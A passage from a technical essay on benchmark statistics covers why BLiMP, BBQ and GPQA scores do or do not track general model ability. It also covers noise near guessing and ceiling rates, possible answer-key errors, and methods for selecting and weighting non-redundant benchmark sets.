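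GPT-2's results already suggested that this forecast was too pessimistic. GPT-2 was trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, between six and seven doublings of the 83 million used to train the best LSTM. At 0.4 points per doubling, its accuracy on islands should have been about 49%, but it was 70.6%. Either accuracy improves faster after a slow start, or GPT-2's different design and larger size helped.

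### Three explanations for BLiMP's low correlations

In Burnell and colleagues' data, BLiMP scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 0.19 with scores on MMLU's exam questions. The data cover 29 models, so the true correlation with GSM8K could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5.

One explanation is that models learn most grammar early, so their BLiMP scores bunch together while their reasoning keeps improving. The GPT-2 results fit this explanation well. The models' BLiMP scores all lay within a point or so of each other, so they would correlate only weakly with scores on a reasoning test on which larger models did much better.

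The bunched scores aren't random, because probability scoring gives the same result every time. If BLiMP's 67,000 pairs were independent, the choice of sentences would add a standard error of only about 0.14 points for a model that gets 85% right. But each set of pairs tests one construction and makes up 1.5% of the total, so a quirk in how a model handles that construction could change its rank among models with similar scores. This explanation works best for models trained on plenty of text. It fits Burnell and colleagues' data less well, where a few small models predicted text much worse than the others.

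Prompting could also weaken the correlations, but not in Burnell and colleagues' study, because its scores came from HELM and used probabilities. It probably affected Maimon and colleagues' results. Across 13 models, their BLiMP factor correlates at −0.81 with Chatbot Arena ratings, so the models people prefer tend to do worse on it. RTE, a simple test of whether one sentence follows from another, correlates with the ratings at −0.83, and BBQ at −0.76.

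Maimon and colleagues suggest that formal entailment and avoiding bias lead to cautious or rigid answers, which people like less. This is hard to believe for RTE, because better models should do better on such an easy reading task. A scoring fault seems more likely. For example, stronger chat models may have explained their answers when they were supposed to give only a label. Desai and colleagues found similar faults in several tests with short written answers. In Maimon and colleagues' study, BLiMP shares at least 62% of its variance with other tasks, so prompting seems to have added a consistent answer-format effect as well as random noise.

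The remaining explanation is that grammatical knowledge is separate from reasoning. BLiMP's correlations with three tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text were between 0.73 and 0.81, too high for a test whose scores were mostly random. So BLiMP measured something repeatable that mathematics tests did not, at least in that set of models. But the high correlations mean that BLiMP adds little for an evaluator who already measures text prediction. All four tests use the model's probabilities, so some of the agreement may come from their shared method.

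Instruction tuning complicates this further. Burnell and colleagues' data include GPT-3 models in four sizes, each with an instruction-tuned version called InstructGPT. These are their scores on the language-modeling factor, in standard deviations from the average model.

| Size, smallest to largest | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | −0.51 | −4.00 |
| Babbage | −0.14 | −1.65 |
| Curie | 0.10 | −0.99 |
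| Davinci | 0.13 | 0.45 and 0.47 (two versions) |

The tuned versions scored much lower at the smallest size and slightly higher at the largest. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the smallest models may lack the capacity to learn to follow instructions without disrupting what they had learned before. The lower factor scores don't necessarily mean that the models lost grammatical knowledge, because a model that assigns lower probability to all ordinary sentences may still rate the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair as the more probable one.

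Mixing tuned and untuned models can also hide a relationship between language modeling and reasoning. The two factors correlate at 0.22 across all 29 models, but at 0.28 among the 21 untuned models and 0.67 among the eight tuned ones. Neither subgroup correlation is precise. The untuned models barely differ in reasoning, which lowers their correlation, and a few extreme models produce most of the correlation among the tuned ones.

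More recent evidence also suggests that the separation is incomplete. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, scored 23 open models by probability and included three of BLiMP's 67 sets as a control. Scores on those three sets predicted accuracy on TimeDial, a test of common sense about time in conversations, although the study used only 60 TimeDial questions.

BLiMP therefore adds distinct information mainly for small base models and models trained on little text, when evaluators score it by probability and do not already measure text prediction. BabyLM, a competition to train models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters, planned to use BLiMP in its tests, which is a reasonable choice. There is much less reason to use it for leading chat models, which evaluators can usually only prompt.

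### One BBQ item in two forms

BBQ also mixes two things, but its two forms make them easier to separate. In Desai and colleagues' gym example, the ambiguous form mentions Maria and John, the question is who is strong, and the correct option is "not answerable".

The second form adds the missing information. An invented version could continue, "Maria lifts 120 kilograms, but John can't lift the empty bar." The correct answer is now Maria, which a model can get from that sentence. A strong stereotype could still lead it to answer John, even though the text contradicts that.

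This difference helps explain why the second form correlated at 0.77 with the general ability of chat models in Ren and colleagues' study and the ambiguous form at −0.37. Better readers do better when the text contains the answer. In the ambiguous form, a model must notice that information is missing and also be willing to leave the question unanswered. A simple formula separates these steps:

ambiguous accuracy = *a* × *t*

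Here *a* is how often the model detects that the text does not settle the question, and *t* is how often it then chooses "not answerable". The formula ignores cases where a model picks the right option by luck. Greater ability should mainly raise *a*, while *t* depends more on how the developer trained the model to behave. A weak but cautious model with *a* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.9 would score 45%. If better reading raised *a* to 0.95, it would score about 86%. A model with *a* = 1 but *t* = 0.6 would score only 60%, because it would choose another option 40% of the time despite always detecting that the text does not settle the question.

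Among weak models, differences in *a* could make ambiguous accuracy rise with ability. Once nearly all models detect the missing information, most of the remaining differences come from *t*, which can rise or fall as models improve. This fits the positive correlation that Ren and colleagues found for base models and the negative one they found for chat models. However, each group had fewer than 30 models, and neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

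### Reporting accuracy alone hides stereotyping

Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy across the two forms, as is usual. These extreme cases show that very different models can get the same average.

| Behaviour | Ambiguous form | Form with the answer in the text | Average accuracy | Ambiguous bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads perfectly, but always follows the stereotype when information is missing | 0% | 100% | 50% | 1 |
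| Reads perfectly, but names either person at random when information is missing | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Always chooses "not answerable" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

If a developer published only the average, these models would look equally biased. Publishing the two accuracies separately would distinguish the third model, but telling the first two apart requires the bias score.

The average is also becoming less useful for telling good models apart. Desai and colleagues found that the best model was less than 5 percentage points ahead of the median model on the gender and race items with the answer in the text, so they used only the ambiguous items for their accuracy scores on these two groups. When nearly all strong models get the easier items right, including those items in the average mostly raises the models' scores without showing how they behave when information is missing.

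The bias score is better, but ability affects it too, because on ambiguous items it shrinks as errors become rarer. Suppose 75% of a model's errors follow the stereotype and 25% go against it, a difference of 0.5. If the model answers 45% of items correctly, its bias score is 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.28. If better reading raised its accuracy to 86%, the score would fall to 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07, even if 75% of its errors still followed the stereotype.

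Users benefit from that improvement because the model makes fewer stereotyped guesses. But a developer who wants to know whether the underlying preference has changed should also report the share of errors that follow the stereotype. That share is unreliable when errors are rare. With only five errors, one different answer would change it by 20 percentage points.

### Why tendencies need not follow ability

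A model fails a question on an ability test if it lacks the knowledge or skill to find the answer. Developers nearly always want higher scores on these tests, so the scores tend to rise together. A test of tendency measures which of several responses a model chooses when it could give any of them. The model in the gym example can easily write "John" or "not answerable", and an instruction can change its choice without teaching it anything about gyms or people.

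Developers may also disagree about which tendency is best, and too much of a good tendency can be harmful. A model that never draws conclusions about people will do well on ambiguous BBQ items but will annoy users when it withholds conclusions that the text supports. Two developers with equally capable models could reasonably choose different levels of caution, and no science or mathematics test could predict the resulting difference in their scores.

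Test conditions matter more for the same reason. Desai and colleagues told models to answer BBQ with only a letter. For FtDA, another collection of bias tests, they used the original paper's long prompt, which included a warning that considering protected characteristics was illegal and could lead to a lawsuit. That warning could make a model with strong stereotypes behave carefully, so its FtDA score may not reflect how it acts in ordinary use.

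Tests of tendency still require some ability, as *a* in the formula shows. A model that does not understand a question cannot show a meaningful preference between the answers. Very weak models may look unbiased because their answers are close to random.

### A low correlation does not make a bias test valid

A low correlation with general ability could mean that a bias test measures bias well, but noise or some consistent peculiarity of the test would also produce a low correlation. Comparing different bias tests helps separate these explanations.

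In Desai and colleagues' data, gender and race scores from the same test correlated far more strongly than gender scores from different tests, so random noise cannot explain most of the pattern. Each test seems to measure something repeatable that is largely specific to that test. The average gap between the two kinds of correlation was 0.66 among models released before October 2024 and 0.78 among later ones, so it has not narrowed as models have improved.

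Some of this disagreement is reasonable. GenMO checks whether changing a character's gender changes a model's moral judgement, while FtDA includes cases where treating groups differently is appropriate, such as some legal questions. A model that ignores group membership completely could do well on GenMO and badly on parts of FtDA, and both results would be correct.

A high correlation with an ability test also doesn't prove that a bias test measures that ability, because two tests can rank models similarly while depending on different skills. CALM, another bias test, correlated at 0.57 with EntityMatching, in which a model decides whether two records describe the same thing. But Desai and colleagues predicted answers to individual questions better when they allowed separate traits for the two tests. The gain was 0.063 on their AUC measure, about five times the average for two tests of the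 same capability.

A stronger check would vary stereotyping while holding ability constant. Researchers could train copies of one model to rely more or less on stereotypes, confirm that the copies understand text equally well, and see whether their scores on several bias tests change in the expected direction. A test whose scores did not change that way would be a poor measure of stereotyping, even if they correlated only weakly with general ability.

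On present evidence, accuracy on BBQ questions whose text contains the answer adds little to what reading and reasoning tests already measure, especially for strong models, which nearly all answer correctly. BBQ's ambiguous questions, which leave out the information needed to answer, do add distinct information about models that read well enough to notice the omission. But these results show how a model handles questions like BBQ's, and a good score is weak evidence that the model will treat job applicants or patients fairly.

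## Whether GPQA measures expert knowledge or general ability

GPQA looked distinctive in Maimon and colleagues' study, where it had the highest loading on a factor that few other tests shared. But in both Epoch AI's and Artificial Analysis's newer data on stronger models, it was the test most closely tied to general ability. Differences in the models, the scoring or the other tests in each collection could explain the contrast.

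### Noise near the guessing rate

A model that guesses on every GPQA Diamond question will score 25% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 198), or about 3.1 percentage points. Error of this kind matters more when the models' true scores are close together. The table applies the usual reliability formula to three invented groups of models. The last column gives the correlation GPQA would have with an error-free measure of the same ability.

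| Group | Average score | Standard error | Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability | Highest likely correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models | 25% | 3.1 points | 3 points | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Weak and strong models together | 50% | 3.6 points | 15 points | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Leading models | 95% | 1.5 points | 1 point | 0.29 | 0.54 |

In the weak group, general ability would seem to explain only half of the variance in GPQA scores even if GPQA measured nothing else.

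Most of Maimon and colleagues' models probably resemble that group. GPT-4 scored only 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, and most of the 60 models are weaker than GPT-4. Maimon and colleagues found that only TruthfulQA's factor rose noticeably with model size (a correlation of 0.72). They conclude that specialised training matters more than size for the other seven factors, including GPQA's. But if most models were close to guessing on GPQA, their scores would show little relation to size however they were trained.

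Noise is probably not the whole explanation. The eight factors explain at least 62% of GPQA's variance, which would be impossible with a reliability of 0.49 unless they had fitted some of the noise. Averaging over three prompts may have raised the reliability. If a model guesses afresh on each prompt, averaging reduces the standard error from 3.1 to 1.8 points and raises the reliability to 0.74.

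The *Safetywashing* study is also evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. Its models were no newer than Maimon and colleagues', and many were small, yet GPQA correlated at 0.78 with chat models' general capability. A correlation that high requires GPQA to have a reliability of at least about 0.61, which on Diamond means the models' true scores had a standard deviation of at least 3.8 points. The *Safetywashing* models varied much more in size than Maimon and colleagues' open models. GPQA scores can therefore correlate with general ability even among fairly weak models, if the models differ enough.

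Sha and Zhao found that one component captured 83% of the variance in scores on GPQA's three versions across 188 models. This doesn't show that GPQA measures a single ability, because the versions are nested, with every Diamond question also appearing in the other two. Even if all 188 models had exactly the same ability, luck on the shared questions would put about 82% of the variance on the first component.

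The scoring may matter too. Maimon and colleagues list GPQA among the tasks with written answers graded by a language model, so their models may not have seen the four options. Without options, the guessing rate would be close to zero. An average score of 3% would then have a standard error of only 1.2 points, though the grader would add errors. The table of scores they released could settle whether the models saw the options, since scores bunched around 25% would suggest that they did and were guessing.

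Differences between the models probably explain much of the contrast, but the newer data also compare GPQA with harder tests. A cleaner experiment would change only the models or only the tests, for example by running a wider range of models on the same 44 tasks. If GPQA scores then correlated strongly with the general factor, the original choice of models would be the main reason GPQA had looked distinct.

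### Recall, derivation and elimination

A model can get a GPQA question right by recalling a specialist fact, working through a derivation or ruling out wrong options. Many questions need more than one of these. In the earlier example about an electron's spin, a model has to know the rule for measurements along a tilted axis and then add the probabilities of two routes to the final result.

Eliminating wrong options can raise scores a lot. A model that knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest will score 55% if it guesses among all four options, but 70% if it can always rule out two wrong ones. The extra 15 points still reflect some knowledge of science, but they don't mean that the model could have produced the answers itself.

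*GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* (From the New World) argues that the test measures narrow expertise. The test's designers made sure that capable people from other fields could not solve the questions, even with a search engine. The questions therefore require specialist training, but that training teaches methods as well as facts. Non-experts scored low even with web access, which suggests that facts alone are not enough, or at least that outsiders can't tell which facts to look for.

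The most direct evidence for the importance of knowledge comes from *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025), which describes a test called KRUX. It works as follows:

1. Extract the pieces of knowledge that a problem requires from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, or from the tested model itself.
2. Add them to the prompt of a model that has had no extra training in reasoning.
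3. Compare its score with its score without the added knowledge. An improvement suggests that missing knowledge was the obstacle, while errors that remain suggest a limit on reasoning.

On GPQA, models given the relevant knowledge did better than models that had extra reasoning training but not that knowledge. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from missing knowledge. But selecting the relevant facts is part of solving a problem. For example, telling a model that each measurement resets an electron's spin also gives it a strong hint about the calculation, so the experiment probably overstates the role of pure recall.

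GPQA seems to depend more on expert knowledge in some subjects than in others. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning models gained a lot from step-by-step solutions in physics but still lagged in chemistry and biology, even though they wrote their longest solutions for chemistry problems. This may be because physics problems can often be solved with a few general laws, while chemistry and biology depend more on particular facts about molecules and organisms. The chemistry questions could also be harder. The biology result is especially uncertain because GPQA Diamond has only 19 biology questions, so a model that gets 60% of them right has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

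*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* also gave models five attempts at each question and concluded that a conventional model is highly likely to produce at least one solution path as accurate as the best reasoning model's. This is weak evidence that conventional models already have the required knowledge or skill but use it unreliably, because a model that guesses at random has a 76% chance of choosing the right option at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.75⁵).

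Researchers could measure how much GPQA questions require derivation by comparing models' answers with and without written working. Inspect Evals prompts models to give only the letter of the chosen option. That would prevent an older model from writing out a calculation, but a reasoning model can still work through the problem before giving its visible answer. For current models, researchers would also have to limit this hidden reasoning.

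Adding a search tool raises a similar problem, because a model has to know what to search for. *RAISE* (2025) describes an experiment that can separate the two difficulties by comparing direct reasoning with breaking a question into smaller ones, each with and without retrieved documents. If documents helped only after a model had broken the question down, knowing what to look up would be part of the difficulty. A small gain from documents would be harder to interpret, because the retrieval system was trained on ordinary factual questions and might miss the specialist documents that GPQA requires.

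*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2026) uses GPT-4o to rate each benchmark question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. Unlike factor loadings, these ratings do not depend on which models take the test. The paper analyses twelve "reasoning" benchmarks, including GPQA, and concludes that designers often make such benchmarks harder by requiring more knowledge, or by making questions longer or less familiar, and rarely by requiring harder reasoning.

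They also cite a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that scored lower on GPQA than on the easier part of an olympiad mathematics test. A model of this size may have learned to reason well without storing much specialist science, which would fit the KRUX result. The two tests may also differ in difficulty, so one model's scores cannot establish why it scored lower on GPQA.

Some evidence also suggests that GPQA measures derivation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that GPQA was still linked to competition mathematics, which requires little specialist science, after the general component was removed. Maimon and colleagues found that a synthetic reasoning test and TriviaQA, a test of general trivia, both loaded at 0.42 on GPQA's factor. These loadings suggest that the factor has as much to do with trivia as with reasoning, although they argue that GPQA differs from TriviaQA because it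 stresses derivations in physics.

A more direct check would compare GPQA with a test of pure recall, such as SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. If SimpleQA scores helped predict GPQA scores among models with equal mathematics scores, recall would contribute something to GPQA performance that mathematical ability does not.

On balance, GPQA seems to require both knowledge and reasoning, and missing knowledge seems to have been a major obstacle for the models of 2025. But this doesn't mean that GPQA measures something distinct from general ability. Larger models trained on more text usually know more and reason better, so scores on a test that requires both will correlate closely with general ability across a wide range of models.

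### The best models are close to the maximum

GPQA Diamond stayed useful for an unusually long time because scores had so much room to rise. That room also helps explain its large weight in the general component, since a test that separates weak, average and strong models will correlate well with overall ability.

GPQA can no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated" in May. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models for the same reason, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

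| Tester | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | GPT-6 Astra, "Xhigh" setting: 96.3% | GPT-6 Astra, "Max" setting: 96.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 95.3% |
| Vals AI, September 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 95.45% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 95.20% | Grok 4.6: 94.70% |

Each question is worth about 0.5 percentage points, so first and third place are about two questions apart in the first row and one and a half in the second. Suppose two models miss seven and nine questions, and five of these are the same. Their ranking then depends on the six questions that only one of them missed, of which one model gets four right and the other gets two. If each model were equally likely to be the one that answered each of these six correctly, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time.

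A model's score can vary between tests by more than the gaps among the leading models in the table. Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Epoch AI measured 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points. Mistral reported 48.6% for Mistral Large 2, while Epoch AI measured 51.3%. Both differences could be due to chance.

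### Possible errors in the answer key

Faulty questions matter more as scores approach 100%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions where the pattern of models' answers favoured an option other than the one in the answer key. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed, or 3.6%. At that rate, about seven of the full set of 198 would be suspect, which is about as many as GPT-6 Astra gets wrong.

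GPT-6 Astra's remaining errors may not be faults in the answer key. On the flagged questions, weaker models typically answered almost at random, while stronger models agreed on a plausible option that the key marks as wrong. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but so would a good question designed to mislead someone with partial knowledge, which is what GPQA's question writers intended. The audit treated GPQA's keys as correct because people without specialist training could not reliably check them.

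GPQA also did no worse than the other benchmarks in the audit. It supplied 165 of the 19,164 questions, and the method flagged 874 questions in total. If the flags had been spread at random, GPQA would have received about 7.5 of them. GPQA's result is consistent with its answer key having fairly few errors, as one would expect when two experts had to choose the keyed answer to each Diamond question.

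Even a few wrong answers in the key would change what the highest scores mean. If six were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%. A model could score 100% only by repeating the key's mistakes, which would suggest that it had memorised the answers or learned the same misconceptions as the experts.

### Harder tests may extend the same scale

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. In the 156-model study, it had a loading of 0.768 on the general factor, so the factor explained 59% of its variance. The other 41% was distinct signal and noise, compared with 11% for GPQA.

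Luck on individual questions can explain very little of that 41%. A score of 5% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If models' true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the test's reliability would be about 0.99.

A difference in difficulty is a better explanation. These invented scores show how it could arise.

| Model | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 4% |
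| B | 45% | 4.5% |
| C | 60% | 5% |
| D | 75% | 10% |
| E | 90% | 35% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Their linear correlation is only 0.81, because the harder test barely separates models A, B and C. A factor analysis based on linear correlations would treat about a third of the variance as not shared by the tests, even though one ability could account for every score. So the loading of 0.768 is weak evidence that Humanity's Last Exam measures something new. It would be stronger evidence if the two tests ranked models differently in the range where both can separate them.

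*SuperGPQA* (2025) extends the GPQA approach to 285 graduate disciplines. Its larger question set should reduce noise, but covering more subjects may not measure more distinct capabilities. For example, models rank in nearly the same order on each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects.

Artificial Analysis also runs CritPt, which consists of research-level physics problems. CritPt could test longer derivations than GPQA does, but its revised version has only 70 problems. If a model solved 30% of them, its score would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, so noise could easily make CritPt appear to measure a distinct capability.

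Tests that change what a model has to do are more likely to add distinct information. AA-Omniscience, another test from Artificial Analysis, measures hallucination as well as factual recall. Its results may depend partly on whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge, as with the written form of TruthfulQA.

Classic reasoning benchmarks use text-only tasks that take people a few hours at most, are easy to grade and are still done better by human experts. Epoch AI suggests changing at least one of these features. In one informal test, its staff showed models labelled furniture parts and an instruction manual, and asked which step first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. Low scores don't show that a test measures something distinct, since it could just be a harder measure of general ability. But visual tests had weights opposite to those of computer-use tests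 in Epoch AI's second component, which is some evidence that visual tests separate models in a way that science questions do not.

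## Choosing a set of benchmarks that does not repeat itself

An evaluator with a table of scores can check whether TruthfulQA, BLiMP or GPQA is worth running. The procedure below combines checks from several studies.

1. State the decision that the scores have to inform.
2. Gather scores for the models that matter to that decision, all tested under the same conditions.
3. Estimate each benchmark's reliability, and check whether scores bunch near the guessing rate or the maximum.
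4. Predict each benchmark from the others, and test the predictions on model families that played no part in fitting them.
5. Group the benchmarks that predict one another well.
6. Keep, merge, replace or drop each benchmark.

The decision comes first because it determines which models belong in the table and what their scores should help predict. Someone choosing between three leading chat models for a medical helpline learns little from correlations among thousands of small open models, and needs scores that help predict, for example, how often the helpline would give wrong advice.

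A regression that predicts one benchmark score from the others should be tested on whole model families left out of the fit, because models from one developer often share training text and methods. A regression fitted to eight versions of a model can predict the ninth from traits they share, which is weak evidence that it would work for a new developer's model. With only 20 or 30 models, the average of the other tests is a safer predictor than a regression with a separate coefficient for each test.

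Reliability and prediction together give a rough estimate of a benchmark's distinct signal:

distinct signal ≈ reliability − held-out R²

For example, if a benchmark has a reliability of 0.90 and the other tests predict its scores with a held-out R² of 0.60, about 30% of its variance is distinct signal. This estimate is somewhat too high if the other tests are noisy, because longer versions of them would predict more of the variance.

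| Result of the checks | Usual choice |
|---|---|
| Reliable, and the other tests predict it poorly | Keep it if the leftover signal helps with the decision |
| Reliable, and similar tests predict it well | Merge them into one score, or drop the most expensive |
| Unreliable, or most models are near the floor or ceiling | Replace it with a longer, easier or harder test |
| Predictable, but needed for a separate decision | Keep it and report it outside the average |

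Whether to keep, replace or merge a benchmark can depend on which models an evaluator is comparing. GPQA Diamond needs replacing when comparing the leading models, because they all score close to the maximum. It is reliable for models ranging from weak to strong, but other hard tests predict its scores well, so an evaluator could merge it with them.

### Comparing pairs and predicting from all the other tests

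Sha and Zhao recommend a quicker, four-step workflow for people who maintain a collection of benchmarks. The maintainers first flag any pair with a rank correlation above 0.9. They then calculate the collection's effective dimensionality, and treat a value below 2 as a sign that the collection needs new kinds of test. They repeat this calculation every quarter as new models appear. Before adding a benchmark, they check that its highest correlation with the existing ones is below 0.7.

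Comparing pairs can miss redundancy that involves several tests. If a benchmark's scores are exactly the average of three unrelated tests, it correlates with each at only 0.58 and passes every pairwise check, yet the three together predict it perfectly. The four steps also don't include a reliability check, though Sha and Zhao advise further statistical tests before anyone retires a benchmark. A noisy test's correlations with the others can easily stay below 0.7, making it look like a useful addition.

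*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applied the same limit of 0.7 to 54 benchmarks in a collection for testing AI agents, and found that only 12 contributed independent signal. The method starts with the benchmark that correlates least with the others, then keeps adding the one that correlates least with those already chosen. A test with random scores would be among the first picks, so some of the 12 may have been chosen because their scores are noisy.

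In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) studied 51 models on 12 benchmarks of skills that a robot needs, such as judging distances or pointing to a free space on a table. They predicted scores on each benchmark from scores on the other eleven, using ridge regression (which shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting) and leaving out one model at a time. They defined a benchmark's uniqueness as 1 − R² for the predictions of the omitted models. Uniqueness ranged from 0.27 for Where2Place, a pointing test, to 0.68 for RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes.

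The two approaches would lead to different decisions on these data. The most similar pairs correlate at 0.88 and 0.86, so neither exceeds Sha and Zhao's limit of 0.9. But when Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each pair into a single score, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places in the average ranking. GPT-4o rose nine places, and MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model trained for robotics, fell nine.

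Nine of the 51 models behind the uniqueness figures are versions of InternVL3.5. When the audit omits one of them, the other eight remain in the regression, which could make the benchmarks look more predictable than they would be for a new model family.

Noise, by contrast, can make a benchmark look more distinct than it is, and Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that they cannot separate noise from distinct signal. Luck in the choice of questions adds only a little noise to RealWorldQA. The test has 765 questions, so a typical model's score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which accounts for about 4% of the variance in scores. Differences in test conditions could matter more, because the audit combines 405 published scores with 159 from its own runs.

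The audit also examined why the benchmarks agree, using nine general tests of language and vision, including GPQA Diamond, to measure general capability. Controlling for it lowered the average correlation between the 12 benchmarks from 0.49 to 0.25. The two most similar pairs still correlated at about 0.8, but the correlation between ERQA, a test of planning for robots, and EmbSpatial, a test of spatial relations, fell from 0.73 to 0.20.

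Adjusting for general capability helps show whether to merge two tests or keep both. If their scores still correlate after the adjustment, the tests probably share something specific and are good candidates for merging. If the scores correlate only because of general capability, a developer who specialised in one of the skills could raise one score without the other, so it is safer to keep both tests.

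Finally, Navasardyan and Davtyan looked for a smaller set of benchmarks. They added one at a time, choosing the largest value of

utility = *g* × (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the candidate's variance that the chosen benchmarks explain. *g* is the Gini coefficient, which measures how widely scores spread relative to their average. Four benchmarks accounted for 78.5% of the total utility of all twelve.

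The choice of these four depends heavily on the Gini coefficient, which favours difficult tests because it divides the spread by the average score. RefSpatial-Bench, a pointing test with an average of 30%, came first with a coefficient of 0.34. Counting errors instead of correct answers leaves the spread unchanged but raises the average to 70%, which lowers the coefficient to 0.15. The coefficient for SAT, a test of reasoning about moving objects (unrelated to the college exam), would rise from 0.10 to 0.21, putting it first. A measure of spread should not depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures, so the standard deviation would be better.

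The 78.5% is probably too high as well. The selection calculated R² on the same models used for fitting, so R² rises by chance as more benchmarks are chosen. By the eleventh step, ten benchmarks were used to predict the scores of 27 models, and even ten predictors of pure noise would give an R² of about 0.38. This makes the later benchmarks look less useful than they are and inflates the share of the first four.

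### How repeated tests distort an average

Suppose an evaluator averages four rescaled tests. Three of them correlate at 0.9 with one another, and the fourth is unrelated to them. The sum of the four scores has a variance of 4 + 6 × 0.9 = 9.4, so the average has these correlations:

with each of the three similar tests: (1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / √9.4 = 0.91

with the fourth test: 1 / √9.4 = 0.33

The average is nearly another version of the repeated test. If the evaluator instead averages the three similar tests first, rescales the result to a variance of 1, and then averages it with the fourth test, the final score correlates at 1/√2, or 0.71, with both the three-test average and the fourth test.

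Merging the three similar tests can reverse a ranking. For example, model A might score one standard deviation above the mean on those three tests and one below it on the fourth, while model B scores at the mean on the three and one standard deviation above it on the fourth. A leads by 0.50 to 0.25 on the plain average, but B leads by 0.50 to 0.02 after merging.

Giving the merged tests and the fourth test equal weight is still a choice. If the merged tests measure medical knowledge and the fourth measures poetry, a hospital might reasonably prefer the plain average of all four, which gives medical knowledge more weight. Merging lets the evaluator choose the weights deliberately instead of letting the number of similar tests determine them.

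No choice of weights can make one average represent two very different tests well. Sha and Zhao prove that if two tests correlate at ρ, the best that an average with positive weights can do is to correlate with both at

√((1 + ρ)/2)

This value is 0.71 for unrelated tests, as in the example, but only 0.42 for MATH and MuSR in the subset of 188 models, where their correlation was −0.64. Evaluators should report such tests separately.

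### The top model often depends on the weights

Sha and Zhao measured how much weighting matters on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tests include the near-duplicates BBH and MMLU-Pro. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and checked whether the model that led under equal weights still came first.

| How far the random weights vary | Share of trials with a different top model |
|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12% |
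| Moderately varied | 19% |
| Every combination equally likely | 38% |
| Mostly concentrated on one or two tests | 63% |

When every combination of weights was equally likely, 23 different models ranked first. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on MATH. That is in the top tenth, but someone who needed a model for mathematics would have chosen badly by following the average.

The leader changes with the weights because the tests disagree about the best models and those models have similar averages. Sha and Zhao attribute this instability to redundancy, but if all six tests ranked the models identically, the same model would lead under any weights. Redundancy has a narrower effect, giving extra weight to whatever BBH and MMLU-Pro share because it counts in two of the six scores.

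Removing MMLU-Pro shows the effect of that extra vote. The overall ranking hardly changes (a Kendall correlation of 0.946, where 1 means the same order), and nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten. But the leader falls to fourth, and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places, because the remaining five tests all gain weight. Sha and Zhao's claim that one of two tests correlated above 0.9 can be removed "without information loss" is roughly true of the information in the scores, but not of the ranking.

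Matching the old average is therefore a poor goal when choosing a smaller set. Sha and Zhao searched every combination of four tests for the one that best reproduced the six-test ranking, and found that it was IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro, which includes both near-duplicates. The original average counts the near-duplicates' shared signal twice, so a set that also counts it twice will match that average well.

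### Keeping every test at a lower weight

Dropping a redundant test saves money, but it also discards evidence if the scores already exist. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, propose keeping all the scores and giving less weight to similar tests. They first fit a curve for each benchmark, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, to put easy and hard tests on one ability scale. Each test's weight is then 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every test, including itself. A test unlike any other gets a weight of 1, and three identical tests get a third each.

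They tried this on developers' published scores for 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. To imitate double counting, they added four copies of one benchmark. This moved models in the ranking by an average of 1.9 places with equal weights and 0.6 places with the similarity weights.

Lin and Lin also compared the full collection with a curated set of ten benchmarks. They withheld whole groups of related benchmarks and tested how well each collection predicted the rankings on them. Among models with at least three of the curated scores, the average rank correlation was 0.804 for the curated set, 0.839 for the full collection with similarity weights, and 0.840 for the full collection with equal weights. The improvement therefore came from keeping more tests, while the similarity weights mainly kept repeated entries from distorting the ranking.

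The advantage of the full collection is less certain than these figures suggest. When Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks whose scores came from inconsistent test conditions, the gain in a broader comparison fell to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

Fixed weights also cause problems when developers report different tests. If a model had a score on only one of three identical tests, the ability they measure would get a third of its intended weight. Lin and Lin solve this by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the tests its developer reports.

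A harder problem is that their similarities come from written descriptions of the benchmarks. The descriptions of BBH and MMLU-Pro, for example, may not show how closely the two benchmarks agree in ranking models. An evaluator with enough scores could instead base the similarities on held-out predictions.

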